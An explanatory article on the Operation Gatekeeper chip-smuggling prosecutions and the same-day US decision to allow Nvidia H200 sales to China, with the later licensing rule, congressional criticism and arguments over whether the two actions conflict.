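# Operation Gatekeeper and the decision to allow Nvidia H200 sales to China

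## The two announcements of 8 December 2025

Operation Gatekeeper is a US federal investigation, based in Houston, into the smuggling of Nvidia AI chips to China. The Justice Department made it public on 8 December 2025, when it announced two arrests and the guilty pleas of a Texas businessman and his company. That afternoon President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell one of the chips in the case, the H200, to approved customers in China. Critics thought the second announcement undercut the first, while officials, Nvidia and some lawyers saw no contradiction. Much of the disagreement depends on what an export licence is and exactly what Trump changed.

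### Why the chips needed a licence

The H100 and H200 are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres for training and running AI systems. Both belong to the company's Hopper generation, which is older than its Blackwell chips. The H200 is essentially the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. US law controls both chips because they have civilian and military uses.

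The control works through licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president restrict exports, and the Commerce Department writes the regulations. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a licence, with input from other agencies. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. A server full of H100s needs a licence to go to Shenzhen or Hong Kong, but not to go from North Carolina to Texas.

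BIS began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. It set a threshold for "total processing performance", a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do, and required a licence to send chips above it to China. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market after the first rule. In his *Criminal Complaint* against one of the Gatekeeper defendants, BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025) stated that the H100 and H200 needed a licence for China throughout the period of the alleged conspiracy.

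Before January 2026, BIS reviewed licence applications for these chips under a "presumption of denial", which meant it would refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas wrote in its press release, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, that export of the chips to China "is strictly prohibited". That was close to true in practice but legally imprecise, because BIS could still grant a licence. The distinction matters because the H200 decision changed how BIS reviews applications and left the licence requirement in place.

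BIS grants permission to export, and its own investigators help to catch people who export without it. They build cases, which the Justice Department prosecutes. Wilful violations of ECRA are crimes, and separate statutes cover smuggling goods out of the country and filing false export information.

### What Hsu admitted

Alan Hao Hsu, a 43-year-old from Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The papers stayed under seal until 8 December. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that Hsu and his associates had "knowingly exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

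Most of the $160 million in exports was only attempted. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said at the news conference that agents had kept roughly $100 million more from going overseas, as reported in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) described the whole $160 million as smuggled out of the United States, which is probably the usual impression. The prosecutors' estimate is separate from the more than $50 million in wire transfers that Hsu and Hao Global received from China, and from the more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash that the government seized.

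The Wire China reviewed Hsu's plea agreement and found orders for over 7,000 chips, all from the computer maker Lenovo. The first order was for 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs) at $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was American, and a courier then flew the goods to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. A second order, for $55.6 million, covered 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. BIS agents stopped the first 32 of those in Atlanta in February 2025. Lenovo said that Hsu had deceived it, and nothing in the court papers indicates that it took part in the scheme.

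Trump decided to allow sales of H200s to China and did not mention H100s. The best-documented shipment to get through held H100s, while H200s made up two-thirds of the order that agents began to intercept in Atlanta.

Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities. He faced up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

### What prosecutors alleged against Yuan and Gong

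Agents arrested Benlin Yuan in Virginia on 28 November and Fanyue Gong, also known as Tom Gong, in New York on 3 December. Both later pleaded not guilty, so the account of their conduct below is the government's allegation.

Yuan, 58, is a Canadian citizen who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate ECRA, an offense that carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Gong, 43, is a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn who owned a small technology company. His charge, conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States, carries up to 10 years.

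Front buyers allegedly obtained the GPUs by claiming that they were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), sworn by a BIS agent in the case against Gong, describes workers in New Jersey replacing Nvidia labels with "SANDKYAN" labels, apparently the name of an invented company, before the goods were shipped with paperwork calling them "adapters". When BIS quietly removed a batch in May 2025, the people waiting for it thought someone had stolen it and offered $1 million for its return. Yuan allegedly helped to organise the inspectors who checked the goods before payment, agreed that the inspectors should not mention China, and later worked on a false story to get the chips released.

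A Hong Kong logistics company connects the two men's cases to Hsu's. Investigators say it sent Hao Global at least $1.5 million and was the ultimate customer for some of the relabelled GPUs. Fox also swore that neither Yuan nor his known co-conspirators had a BIS licence, or a pending application for one, for any of the hardware.

### What Trump's post granted

In *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post*, time-stamped 4:29 p.m. Eastern, Trump (2025) wrote that he had told President Xi Jinping of China that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers in China, and other Countries". He attached conditions "that allow for continued strong National Security" but did not specify them. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not "part of this deal". He said the Commerce Department was "finalizing the details" and the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers.

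Trump wrote only that "$25%" would go to the United States, without saying who would pay or what the percentage applied to. News reports interpreted this differently. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) describes it as a fee on the sales, while the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Feds Bust Ring Smuggling Next-Gen Chips To China* describes it as a quarter of the profits, which would be a much smaller sum.

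The post did not amend any regulation. For the next five weeks, companies still needed a licence to send H200s to China, and the written policy was still to presume denial.

The administration had already allowed sales of a weaker chip, the H20, earlier in 2025. At his news conference, Ganjei compared the gap between the smuggled chips and the models approved for export to "the difference between shooting a bullet and throwing a bullet", according to Covering Katy News. By that evening the president had promised to add the H200, until then restricted, to the approved models.

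### The January 2026 rule

On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the promise into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect two days later. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS tied the change directly to Trump's announcement of 8 December. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews qualifying applications case by case, with no presumption of denial.

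There is no published list of "approved customers". A Chinese buyer becomes one when BIS approves a licence that names it. Military and military-intelligence users are out, as are companies on the US government's restricted lists, and neither group may use the chips remotely. To get case-by-case review, an exporter must also certify or show several things:

- Sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take manufacturing capacity away from chips meant for them.
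- The total computing power of the product shipped to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States, with no stake in the deal, will test each shipment before it leaves. It may test a sample.
- The buyer has physical security and screens its own customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

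An application with neither the required certification nor a commitment to supply it before export is again subject to the presumption of denial. A complete application is reviewed but can still be refused.

The new policy also applies only to exports from the United States. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), BIS still presumes denial of applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, transfer them between parties inside China, or sell them to Chinese-owned companies operating outside China.

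BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples and extended the policy to "less advanced chips" already on sale in the United States. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS did not name the H100, but that chip has the H200's processor and slower memory, so it should fall under any limits that the H200 meets. If so, the rule goes further than Trump's post and covers both chips that Hsu admitted smuggling.

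The rule does not include the 25% payment, which would probably be collected through a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on semiconductors with the same performance thresholds. In December, a White House official had told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the chips would travel from Taiwan, where they are made, to the United States for a security inspection before going to China. The laboratory test now makes that stop compulsory, which would bring the chips through US customs.

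### Which came first

Both announcements came on Monday, 8 December, but some reports put them on different days. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 9 December that news of Gatekeeper had come "one day after" Trump's decision. *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025), Newsio's repost of a CNBC story, dates the announcement of the case to Tuesday. The US attorney's list of speakers for the news conference, *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025), is dated Monday, and by 10 December The Washington Times itself put both events on the same day.

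The order within Monday is harder to pin down because only Trump's post has a reliable clock time. Two accounts agree that the prosecutors went first but differ on the gap. The Daily Caller News Foundation put it at "less than an hour", which would mean the Justice Department made its announcement after 3:29 p.m. Six months later, Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) said that Trump had posted "hours after" the department first announced the charges. Both could be right if one counted from the written release and the other from the news conference or the unsealing of the court papers, but that is a guess.

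The regulatory news service MLex's log is poor evidence of which announcement came first, because it records when MLex filed each item. It lists *Trump says he will allow H200 advanced chip sales in China* (2025) at 23:00 GMT and *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) at 23:49, so a reader could easily conclude that Trump's announcement came first. But Trump had posted at 21:29 GMT, an hour and a half before MLex filed its item on the post.

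The news site Semafor had reported the leaked H200 plan before Trump posted, as its technology editor, Albergotti (2025), noted in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. Reuters reported that Nvidia's shares rose 3% during the trading day on that report, then another 2% after hours on Trump's post. The plan was therefore public before the New York market closed at 4 p.m., and if the Daily Caller's timing is right, it may have been public before the Justice Department issued its release.

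No public source shows that anyone planned for the announcements to coincide, or that either the White House or the Houston prosecutors knew what the other was about to announce. Trump decided after weeks of deliberation with advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), and the prosecutors went public five days after arresting their last announced defendant. The Houston office's use of "strictly prohibited" suggests that it may not have expected the president's post, though this is thin evidence. The only visible overlap is the Commerce Department, whose head of BIS enforcement in Dallas was on the speakers' list in Houston on the day Trump said Commerce was working out the terms of H200 sales. But a field enforcement office need not have known what the department's leadership was negotiating, and nothing on the public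 record shows that this one did.

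## The argument that the decision undercut the prosecution

The Justice Department announced Gatekeeper on the same day that the president cleared the H200, one of the two chip models in the case, for sale to China. The department's press release gave critics of that decision their strongest quotations. In it, Ganjei called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and said that the country that controlled them would control AI, and therefore the future. The warnings came from Washington as well as Houston, as John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, promised in the same release to "protect this edge".

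Some critics concluded that the government had contradicted its own account of the danger. A different worry is that would-be smugglers and jurors will now take the offence less seriously. Many critics, though, argued only that the sale would harm US security, which could be true whatever happens to the prosecution. Several of the lawmakers quoted most often never mentioned Gatekeeper. News coverage often treated these claims as one, but they need different evidence.

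### Lawmakers who quoted the prosecutors

On 9 December, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused the administration of contradicting itself. He quoted Ganjei's statement and said that Trump "should listen to his own DOJ", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*. Two days later, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, asked whether Trump would "muzzle his own Justice Department" to hide the danger from the public, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*.

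On 12 December Warren, Schumer and five other Democratic senators wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and asked whether he agreed with the Justice Department that H200s are "integral to modern military applications" and that smuggling them threatens national security (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). If Lutnick agreed, he would have to explain why his department was about to license the same chips, and if he disagreed, he would be rejecting the prosecutors' public reason for a case that his own agents had helped to build.

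The senators also asked whether national security officials at the Justice Department had taken part in the decision and, if so, what position they took. This is probably the more useful question, because an answer would show whether the White House overrode the prosecutors' view of the chips or never asked for it.

Gabe Amo of Rhode Island and Gregory Meeks of New York, both Democrats, led a similar letter from House members on 12 January 2026, the day before BIS issued its rule. They complained that Trump had approved the sales "mere hours" after the department's warning (Office of Representative Amo, 2026). They also wrote that the 25% payment was "likely illegal", because ECRA forbids the government to charge fees in connection with export licences, and that it gave officials a financial reason to approve more chips than security would justify. Prosecutors accuse Yuan of conspiring to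 violate the same law. If the two lawmakers are right, the administration was planning to breach one part of the statute while prosecuting him under another, though a tariff might avoid the ban on fees.

Ganjei was talking about what the chips can do, and a licence does not change that. His comparison at the news conference, between shooting a bullet and throwing one, helps the critics even more than the passage they quoted, because it treated the H200 as dangerous and the president allowed its sale to China within the day. The administration's best answer is that its conditions determine who gets the chips, since Ganjei also spoke of "those who would use it against American interests". That answer depends on how well the conditions work.

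### Critics who attacked only the sale

On 8 December, the day of both announcements, eight Senate Democrats called the sale "a colossal economic and national security failure" in a joint statement (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Shaheen, Coons, National Security Democrats Statement on President Trump’s Decision*, 2025). They argued that the chips would help China's military build deadlier weapons and carry out better cyberattacks, and would remove what the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had described as its biggest obstacle to competing with US firms. They did not mention the smuggling case, but four of them (Warren, Bennet, Andy Kim and Elissa Slotkin) four days later signed the letter to Lutnick that mentioned it.

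Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had a different complaint. In *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025), he called the administration's export policy "haphazard and transactional" and said it had no coherent strategy for competing with China. He did not mention Gatekeeper, although CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* quotes his statement in discussing the contrast between the two announcements. He was concerned about whose chips, tools and cloud services the world's AI developers will use, and someone could share that concern and still favour selling some chips to China as part of a plan.

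The Republican-chaired House Select Committee on China criticized the decision on X on 9 December. *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips* (Fang, 2025) quotes the committee as citing analysis that the H200 has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the best Chinese chip. The committee expected China to use the imported chips for its military and for surveillance, copy the technology, and try to put Nvidia out of business. None of the quoted passages mentions the arrests.

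A 32% lead is hard to reconcile with the eight senators' claim that H200s are "vastly more capable than anything China can make". The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, offered a way to do so in his own letter to Lutnick, which the House China Select Committee (2025) published on 12 December. He argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the performance of any one chip or server. He wrote that Huawei's best system beats a comparable Nvidia one but needs more than five times as many chips. The key components of Huawei's leading chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, so China may not be able to make it in quantity, or at all.

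On this view, the harm depends mostly on how many H200s China gets. Moolenaar feared it would get "potentially millions". The January rule limits China to half the computing power that US customers have received of the same product, which could still allow a very large number.

Analysts outside Congress mostly made similar arguments. In the "Inside the Ring" column of The Washington Times (2025), Bill Gertz quoted an article by Josh Hodges, a member of a congressional commission on China, and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. They wrote that exporting the chips would "plug a gaping hole in China's tech stack", and asked what kind of runner wins a race by equipping an opponent. Gertz discussed the decision alongside the arrests, but he overstated the case by writing that the smuggled chips were meant for the Chinese military. Prosecutors had said in their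 release that the chips have military uses, but they did not identify the Chinese military as the customer.

Researchers also estimated how long the United States would have kept its lead without the sale. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a report the day before the decision, which the Daily Caller News Foundation summarised. The report said the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Trump had already cleared, and did not expect China to produce an equivalent before late 2027. Amo and Meeks gave a date of 2028. If either date is right, the sale gives up a lead of about two years, a serious but temporary loss.

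### Where Republicans stood

Schumer asked on the Senate floor where his Republican colleagues' outrage was. In early coverage, Gertz wrote that "several Republicans and Democrats" had criticised the plan but named no Republican member, and IANS's *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* quotes only Democrats.

Moolenaar, the clearest Republican critic, was careful not to criticize the president. He wrote that the sale "risks undercutting" an advantage that Trump had won in his first term, and asked for a briefing on the evidence behind it. He cited smuggling as a sign that the controls worked, since they had forced China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". He didn't mention Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department had announced four days earlier. He may have left it out because quoting Ganjei would have meant accusing Trump of contradicting his own government,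 whereas a pure security argument could pass as loyalty to Trump's earlier policy. This is a guess, but it fits the letter's wording.

Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after the decision. The bill would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish advocacy group, lists Moolenaar and five other Republicans as original cosponsors: Bill Huizenga, Keith Self, Young Kim, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood.

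No sitting Republican seems to have published a defence of the sale comparable to Moolenaar's letter. The closest equivalent is a column by Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for keeping chip controls out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

The parties still assigned blame differently a year later, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026. In the opening statements, Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman, blamed companies and individuals for evading the controls and did not mention the H200 decision, while Warren asked why "our government" had let Huang put security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two other Republicans, Katie Britt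 of Alabama and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, attacked Huang's judgment and credibility, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

### What became of the bills

In their December 2025 letter, Warren and her colleagues cited two Senate bills as evidence that lawmakers of both parties wanted limits. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority, and the SAFE Chips Act would ban exports of advanced chips to certain countries. Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to strip the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders have agreed to attach some chip measures to this year's defence bill, but not the SAFE Chips Act. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it separately.

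The AI OVERWATCH Act did better. Mast's committee advanced it in January 2026, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026), and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his version into the Senate's defence bill in July. On 3 December Scott endorsed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed to be included in the final package. As of 4 December Congress had not passed that package, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days.

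The act would not reverse the H200 decision. By Faisal's account, it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but Trump had already excluded those from the deal. The government could keep licensing H200s case by case, although Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. This explains how Banks could present a bill that grew out of the backlash as support for the president. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he said it would "reinforce President Trump's policy".

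Another bill in the package, the Chip Security Act, addresses the kind of smuggling in Gatekeeper more directly. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. These measures could expose a server that is declared for Singapore and sent to Hong Kong, but they might do less about goods that smugglers buy domestically and then export under false labels.

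### Would smugglers be less afraid?

Saying that the decision undercut the prosecution usually implies that, beyond causing embarrassment, it will make the next smuggler bolder or the next jury more lenient. No lawmaker made that argument outright in the letters and statements described above. Meeks came closest when he said, in remarks quoted by IANS, that Trump was handing America's edge to "the very companies trying to evade US export controls".

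A smuggler weighs the profit against the chance of getting caught and the likely punishment. Trump's post didn't change the criminal law or the maximum sentences, so it could weaken deterrence only by changing what smugglers expect. They might think that prosecutors will lose interest in H200 cases, or that the White House will tell prosecutors to drop them, which was the fear behind Warren's "muzzle" question. They might expect judges and jurors to treat unlicensed exports leniently when the president is willing to let Nvidia sell the same chip to China. Or the arrests might not have deterred them because they never heard about them. The Wire China (2026) reported that the row over the H200 overshadowed the Gatekeeper announcement.

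The decision could sway jurors only if they knew about it, or the judge let the defence tell them, and they thought it relevant to defendants who allegedly used false labels to hide their shipments at a time when nobody could count on a licence. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant wilfully broke the law, not that a chip is dangerous. Some jurors might still be reluctant to convict, but the false labels should make that less likely. The decision cannot have affected Hsu's guilty plea, which he entered two months earlier.

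Even if the decision makes smugglers less afraid, it could still reduce smuggling, because Chinese companies that can buy H200s legally have less reason to pay a smuggler's premium. This effect may have been small, though. Military buyers and blacklisted companies still cannot get licences, Chinese regulators were reportedly planning their own limits on purchases, and Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026, according to Faisal.

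The bigger problem is that deterrence was already weak before the decision. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, when there was no H200 deal to send a mixed message. Amo and Meeks cited that estimate in their letter. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the center, blamed "chronic underresourcing" at BIS and said, according to CyberScoop, that a single shipment of high-end chips had cost more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget. If smugglers mostly respond to the odds of getting caught, more inspectors would deter them far more than a consistent message would.

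Later smuggling is therefore poor evidence for the critics. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were still smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but this was common before the decision too. The center's estimates are also so wide that smuggling could double without anyone being able to show it.

Better evidence would be messages in which smugglers discuss the decision and conclude that the risk has fallen. A rise in H200 smuggling relative to Blackwell smuggling would also support the argument, because legal sales and the H200's age should both have the opposite effect. So would a run of lighter sentences or dropped charges in H200 cases but not in Blackwell cases. Nobody appears to have published such findings.

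The decision did create a disclosure problem for the Houston prosecutors, though this has little to do with deterrence. Bloomberg Tax reported that the judge ordered them in June 2026 to give the defence internal White House material on the relaxed export policy, after indicating that he might dismiss the case if they did not.

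## The argument that the two actions were consistent

A government can relax a rule and still prosecute people who broke it beforehand. Elly Rostoum, a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis and a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that whatever the White House decides later, the Justice Department "still has an obligation to prosecute violations of the laws as they existed". She added that smuggled chips disappear into "unknown end-uses with zero accountability", so even someone who wants to sell chips to China should want smugglers prosecuted.

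"Obligation" is a little strong, since prosecutors choose which cases to bring, but the legal point is sound. The new policy would have done little to help Hsu, as one of his shipments shows.

### The 32 baseboards in Atlanta

The 32 baseboards that BIS stopped in Atlanta in February 2025 held 256 chips. The buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, but Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand, according to The Wire China. The lie helped because a real Thai customer would not have needed a licence, while a shipment to Hong Kong did. BIS would have reviewed an application for that licence with a presumption of denial.

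Under the January 2026 rule, the same shipment would still need a licence, and Hsu would probably still not get one. Nvidia can easily provide the supply data that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires for case-by-case review, but a shell company in Houston that buys from Lenovo would have to get that data from Nvidia. The applicant must also describe the security at the site where the chips will end up, which would mean naming whoever was behind Fortune Global. Sending the boards through Thailand would not help either, because the new policy does not cover re-exports.

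CyberScoop reported that BIS agents found "incorrect and misclassified shipping information" on the Atlanta shipment. False paperwork is a crime under both policies, because the January rule did not change the laws against it. Even a licensed exporter could not lawfully describe GPU boards as something else.

So the rule improves the chances of an honest applicant with an eligible customer, and Hsu was not one.

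### How well BIS vets the buyers

Rostoum's contrast between legal sales and an unmonitored black market depends on how well BIS monitors the legal sales. The best evidence on this is BIS's licensing records, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The January rule's exclusions do not mention that list.

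Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that, according to the committee, every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under sanctions. Mast said it would be a "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales involving them, but he did not say that it had. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that, according to three people, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

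Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. BIS said that several agencies had a say in the decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four and said this did not look like approving everything "willy nilly".

I think this weakens Rostoum's argument but doesn't defeat it. A licence gives BIS a named buyer and enforceable conditions, and Hsu's shipments gave it neither. But if the named buyer turned out to be a front, the licence would have helped conceal the real buyer, as Hsu's Thai customer did.

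### Huawei, older chips and a share of the money

Officials defended the sale mainly on economic grounds. Trump promised in his post that it would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

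The security argument was about Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump had concluded that the sale was less risky because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to China to flooding the Chinese market with them.

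David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a version of this argument on the record on 12 December, saying that by selling China "lagging" chips, "you can take market share away from Huawei", according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. The administration also justified the sale on the grounds that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips. Some officials saw the sale as a compromise because Nvidia had pushed to export a version of Blackwell.

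The Huawei argument makes the two announcements harder to reconcile. If Huawei already sells a chip as good as the H200, smuggled H200s add little to China's strength and Ganjei exaggerated the danger. If Ganjei was right about the danger, the sale needs a better justification.

Some evidence supports the comparison. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips to make up for each chip's weakness. Even Moolenaar, who opposed the sale, accepted that Huawei's best system beats a comparable Nvidia one. The 910C also comes close to the H100 on paper.

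The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) cites researchers at DeepSeek who found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as the H100 in practice. Huawei plans no chip that beats the H200 until late 2027.

The bigger problem is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to supply China with computing power comparable to Nvidia's, even if its system is comparable. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, enough for about 520 CloudMatrix systems if Huawei used every one. Even assuming four times that output, the council estimated Huawei's total computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% by 2027.

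The council estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) predicted no fundamental change, partly because China did not want the chips. That prediction has been more accurate so far, but only because Beijing has kept most of the chips out.

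"They're rejecting our chips," Sacks had already said in the same interview, four days after Trump's post, and he blamed China's wish to support Huawei. The council thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was a negotiating tactic. Beijing kept restricting imports after winning access to the H200, which makes Sacks's explanation look more likely, though Beijing could be holding out for Blackwell.

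The administration still barred sales of Blackwell chips to China, so it kept a limit on which chips could be sold, although it had raised that limit from the H20 to the H200 within months.

The government took a share of the sales through a 25% tariff. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter, so the tariff might have raised about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price. This gives the government a reason to prefer licensed sales to smuggling, which brings in no revenue, but it does not make the sales safer. Even CSIS's *Export Controls*, an article from a Washington think tank that opposes tighter limits on H200 sales, lists the tariff as a use of export controls for something other than national security.

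### Nvidia's position

Nvidia welcomed the decision. Within days it argued that "three years of overbroad export controls" had helped America's foreign competitors, Transport Topics reported. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until he resigned in November 2026, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

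Nvidia also played down smuggling. Fang reported that when the Justice Department announced Gatekeeper, a company spokesperson said that even second-hand sales of older products face "strict scrutiny and review". That statement does not cover the Hsu case, because he bought new hardware from Lenovo. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that Nvidia "really isn't to blame" if a server builder fails to check its buyers, and asked whether Lenovo should have done more.

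Nvidia told the same publication that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". It said that data centres are complex systems and that it does not support or repair restricted products. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, partly agreed. He thought schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs that the most advanced AI models need. But he said that quantities like Hsu's could still go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters, for which his 7,000 or so GPUs would be plenty.

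Nvidia disputes the military part of this argument, saying that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that Chinese military guidelines and tenders favour Huawei's chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which makes "millions" more plausible than an output of 200,000 a year would suggest. Some military laboratories could still buy Nvidia's chips despite a general preference for domestic ones, and Heim said only that such users "may" be getting them.

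A February 2026 Reuters report also casts doubt on the "nonstarter" claim. In it, an unnamed senior US official said that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import.

Nvidia has a financial reason both to lobby for legal sales and to play down smuggling. Huang valued China's data-centre market at $50 billion for 2025, and analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought H200s alone could bring in $10 billion a year. Nvidia also gets paid when a company like Lenovo buys its chips, wherever they end up. Its claim about large clusters is easier to trust because Heim broadly agrees with it.

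### Many licences, few sales

For months after the decision, the main obstacle to legal sales was Beijing. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" even with a US licence, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering them, according to CSIS. On 24 February David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

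BIS kept approving licences anyway. Its records to 11 May list 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The records mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told Congress that "very few" shipments had taken place and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

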